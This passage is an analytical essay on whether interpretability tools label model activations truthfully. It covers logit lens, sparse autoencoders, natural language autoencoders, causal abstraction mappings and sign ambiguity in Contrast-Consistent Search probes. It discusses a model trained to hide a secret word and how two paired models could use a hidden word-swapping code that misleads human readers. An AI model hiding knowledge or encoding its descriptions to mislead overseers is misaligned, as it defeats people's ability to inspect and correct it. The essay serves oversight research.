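Some tools put labels on parts of a model's activations instead of answering questions about them. In *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) used two of these tools to recover a secret word from a model trained to hide it. The *logit lens* takes activations from partway through the network and converts them directly into words from the model's vocabulary. A *sparse autoencoder* breaks the activations into many features, and a person or another model then labels each feature by looking at the texts that activate it most.

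Suppose one feature is active when the diamond is in the vault and another is active when the glass copy is in the vault, but someone has swapped their labels. The owner watches a display that lights up each label when the feature it is attached to is active. If only the copy is in the vault, the display lights up "diamond in the vault". The swap changes which feature each label is attached to without changing the rule for lighting the labels, so the mistake works like a partial permutation.

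Suppose the display also changes its rule, so that each label lights up when the *other* feature is active. The owner then sees the right labels at the right times, though an engineer might find the wiring confusing. "Diamond in the vault", for example, lights up exactly when the diamond is in the vault. The same applies to a tool that builds sentences from separate labels for "the diamond", "the vault" and "is in", provided that all the labels shift together.

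A wrong label is therefore dangerous when the owner relies on it alone, or when the rest of the tool works as before. *When activation oracles learn not to read* (2026) describes such an isolated failure. An oracle couldn't name one particular concept, although the researchers could still decode it from the oracle's middle layers. The fault was in the step from the internal representation to the output word, and the oracle was usually confident in its wrong answers. This failure changes what the oracle says, so a question about that concept is enough to expose it, even though the case sounds like a puzzle about reference.

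### Descriptions that nobody marks

Labels can shift together much more freely in a *natural language autoencoder*. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues trained two language models as a pair in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (2026). The verbalizer describes an activation in English, and the reconstructor tries to recover the activation from that description alone. Training rewards the pair for accurate reconstruction without checking whether the description is true.

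This allows the verbalizer and reconstructor to use a code. Let V be the verbalizer, R the reconstructor and h an activation, so the reconstruction is R(V(h)). Let c be any one-to-one recoding of texts, such as one that swaps "rabbit" and "mouse". If the verbalizer applies c to all its descriptions and the reconstructor first undoes it, the reconstruction is R(c⁻¹(c(V(h)))), which is still R(V(h)).

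Unlike a full permutation, this recoding changes the sentences that people read. If the model is planning a line about a rabbit, the description uses the word "mouse" instead of "rabbit". A test that scores answers misses only relabellings that don't change the answers, but a reconstruction score can also miss relabellings that mislead the reader.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that the reconstruction objective doesn't require a description to be connected in meaning to the activation. For that connection, they rely on first training both models on ordinary English summaries of texts, and on a penalty that limits how far the verbalizer's wording drifts.

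Paraphrasing the descriptions, reordering their points or translating them into French before reconstruction reduced accuracy only slightly. This is good evidence against a hidden code that depends on exact wording. But these tests would not detect a recoding that swapped rabbits and mice under every synonym and in French too.

Another experiment can detect that kind of recoding. Claude Opus 4.6 was partway through a rhyming couplet, and the description of its activation suggested that it planned to end with "rabbit". The researchers changed the rabbit words in the description to mouse words, reconstructed an activation from each version, and pushed the model in the direction of the difference between the two activations. The push worked about half the time, and the most common endings became "mouse" and "house". If the descriptions had swapped the words for the two animals, putting "mouse"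 into them would have pushed the model towards "rabbit".

This result is relevant to relabelling because it connects the words in the description with the words the model writes. It supports the ordinary reading of the descriptions.

The descriptions also contain many false details, a problem separate from reference and training agreement. For a text about Korean historical records, one description named a source that the text never mentioned. Claims about a text's general theme were more reliable, as were claims that recurred in the descriptions of several neighbouring words.

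### Mappings that fit too easily

Some researchers go further and claim that a network carries out a particular algorithm. One standard for such claims, *causal abstraction*, requires a mapping from the network's internal states to the algorithm's variables, such that changing a state has the same effect on the output as changing the corresponding variable. Most studies use linear mappings, but the standard doesn't require them.

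*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proved that, under reasonable assumptions, any network can be mapped to any algorithm if there is no limit on how complicated the mapping can be. The result doesn't depend on what the network has learned, so even an untrained network with random weights can be mapped to an algorithm.

A simplified case shows how correct answers can come entirely from the mapping between a network's internal states and sentences. Suppose a diamond and another stone are each either in the vault or in the street, which gives four arrangements, and an untrained network happens to respond to each arrangement with a different internal state. A lookup table could pair the two states for arrangements with the diamond in the vault with "The diamond is in the vault", and the other two with "The diamond is in the street". It would always give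 the right answer, but the network would have learned nothing about diamonds, because whoever wrote the table worked out which sentence goes with each state.

The result concerns agreement in training more than reference. Two tables can match on every state people have checked and differ on an unchecked one, and an unrestricted mapping can fit false answers as easily as true ones. A Gödelizer relies on the same freedom to choose any mapping, which a full permutation lacks.

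Requiring linear mappings would exclude most lookup tables, much as Lewis's preference for natural properties excludes grue. But Sutter and colleagues argue that researchers who drop that requirement have no principled way to decide how much complexity to accept for a better fit, which is the dilemma their title refers to.

More than one explanation can fit even a very small network. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, studied networks that had learned simple functions of true-or-false inputs and were small enough that the researchers could list every candidate explanation. They found that several parts of a network could each reproduce its behaviour, that one part could have several interpretations, and that several algorithms could match the same network.

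Some electronic gates output a high voltage only when both input voltages are high. Two interpretations fit such a gate perfectly. If high voltage means "true", the gate computes "and". If low voltage means "true", it computes "or", because the output is low whenever at least one input is low.

The finding that one part of a mechanism can have several interpretations bears more directly on reference than the results on activation oracles do, because it concerns what the parts stand for. The owner has little reason to worry about it if the rival explanations predict the same outputs. A function of two true-or-false inputs has only four cases, so explanations that agree on all four can never diverge. But new situations keep arising in a vault, so she can't be sure that explanations that have agreed so far will continue to agree.

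### A probe that can't tell true from false

The gate's two readings do no harm as long as the people setting the inputs and reading the output use the same convention. Contrast-Consistent Search shows what can happen when nothing fixes the convention. Burns, Ye and colleagues introduced this method in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022) to build a probe that detects what a model knows without any labelled answers.

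It turns each yes-or-no question into two statements, one ending in "Yes" and the other in "No", and records the model's activations for both. It subtracts the average activation of all the "Yes" statements from each of them, and does the same for the "No" statements, so that the probe can't simply detect the last word. The probe then gives the two statements probabilities of being true, p⁺ and p⁻. Training reduces the sum of two quantities:

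- consistency loss: [p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]²
- confidence loss: [the smaller of p⁺ and p⁻]²

The first is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1, as they should for a statement and its negation. The second stops the probe from giving everything a probability of 0.5. The probe answers the question by averaging p⁺ and 1 − p⁻.

Now suppose someone exchanges true and false by replacing every probability p with 1 − p.

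| Probe | p⁺ | p⁻ | Consistency loss | Confidence loss | Probability of "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.9 |
| Reversed | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.1 |

The consistency loss is always the same for both probes because it is the square of p⁺ + p⁻ − 1, and the exchange only changes the sign of that number. The confidence loss is also the same whenever the two probabilities add up to 1. So the training objective can't distinguish a probe for truth from a probe for falsehood. Mallen and colleagues call this the *sign ambiguity*.

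A reversed probe gives the opposite answer to every question, while a permutation of reference changes no answers. The reversal may resemble the inscrutability of reference because in both cases the evidence stays the same after a systematic exchange. It isn't a failure to agree with training either, because training supplied no answers.

A few labelled questions are enough to fix the probe's sign, since its answers can be reversed if most of them are wrong. Burns and colleagues scored each test set both ways and kept the better result, so a probe that was right 30% of the time would count as 70% accurate. Scored this way, the method averaged 71.2% across five models, compared with 67.2% for asking the models directly. Choosing the better-scoring sign can make a useless probe look good, so Mallen and colleagues compared their results with those of randomly weighted probes.

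Burns and colleagues also explain how to fix the sign without labels. Suppose the probe puts two statements in different groups, so that one is true and the other false. Joining them with "and" gives a false statement and joining them with "or" gives a true one, so whichever group contains the "and" statement is the false group. This works only if the model evaluates combined statements correctly.

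It also requires "and" and "or" to keep their usual meanings. If someone swapped their meanings and also swapped true and false, the reversed reading would pass the test, as in Massey's example of a translation that turns affirmation into negation. But the statements are in English and the owner knows what "and" means, so she can rule that reading out.

Later work suggests that the sign is the smaller problem. According to *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024), subtracting the averages removes the most prominent difference between the paired statements, but the next most prominent one may not be knowledge. In the quirky models, Contrast-Consistent Search recovered 54% of the gap on Bob's hard questions when trained only on Alice's easy ones. When trained on all the examples, as the method is meant to be used, it recovered only 15%, even though the researchers used correct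 answers to set the sign.

Canavan and colleagues tested the method again on arithmetic solutions, adding features such as verb tense and punctuation that were unrelated to whether the solutions were correct. The probes did worse when those features were more prominent. This is closer to a failure of training agreement, since a probe for tense can satisfy the same objective as a probe for truth. Reversing the answers of a probe for something unrelated to truth doesn't help, because they are right about half the time either way.
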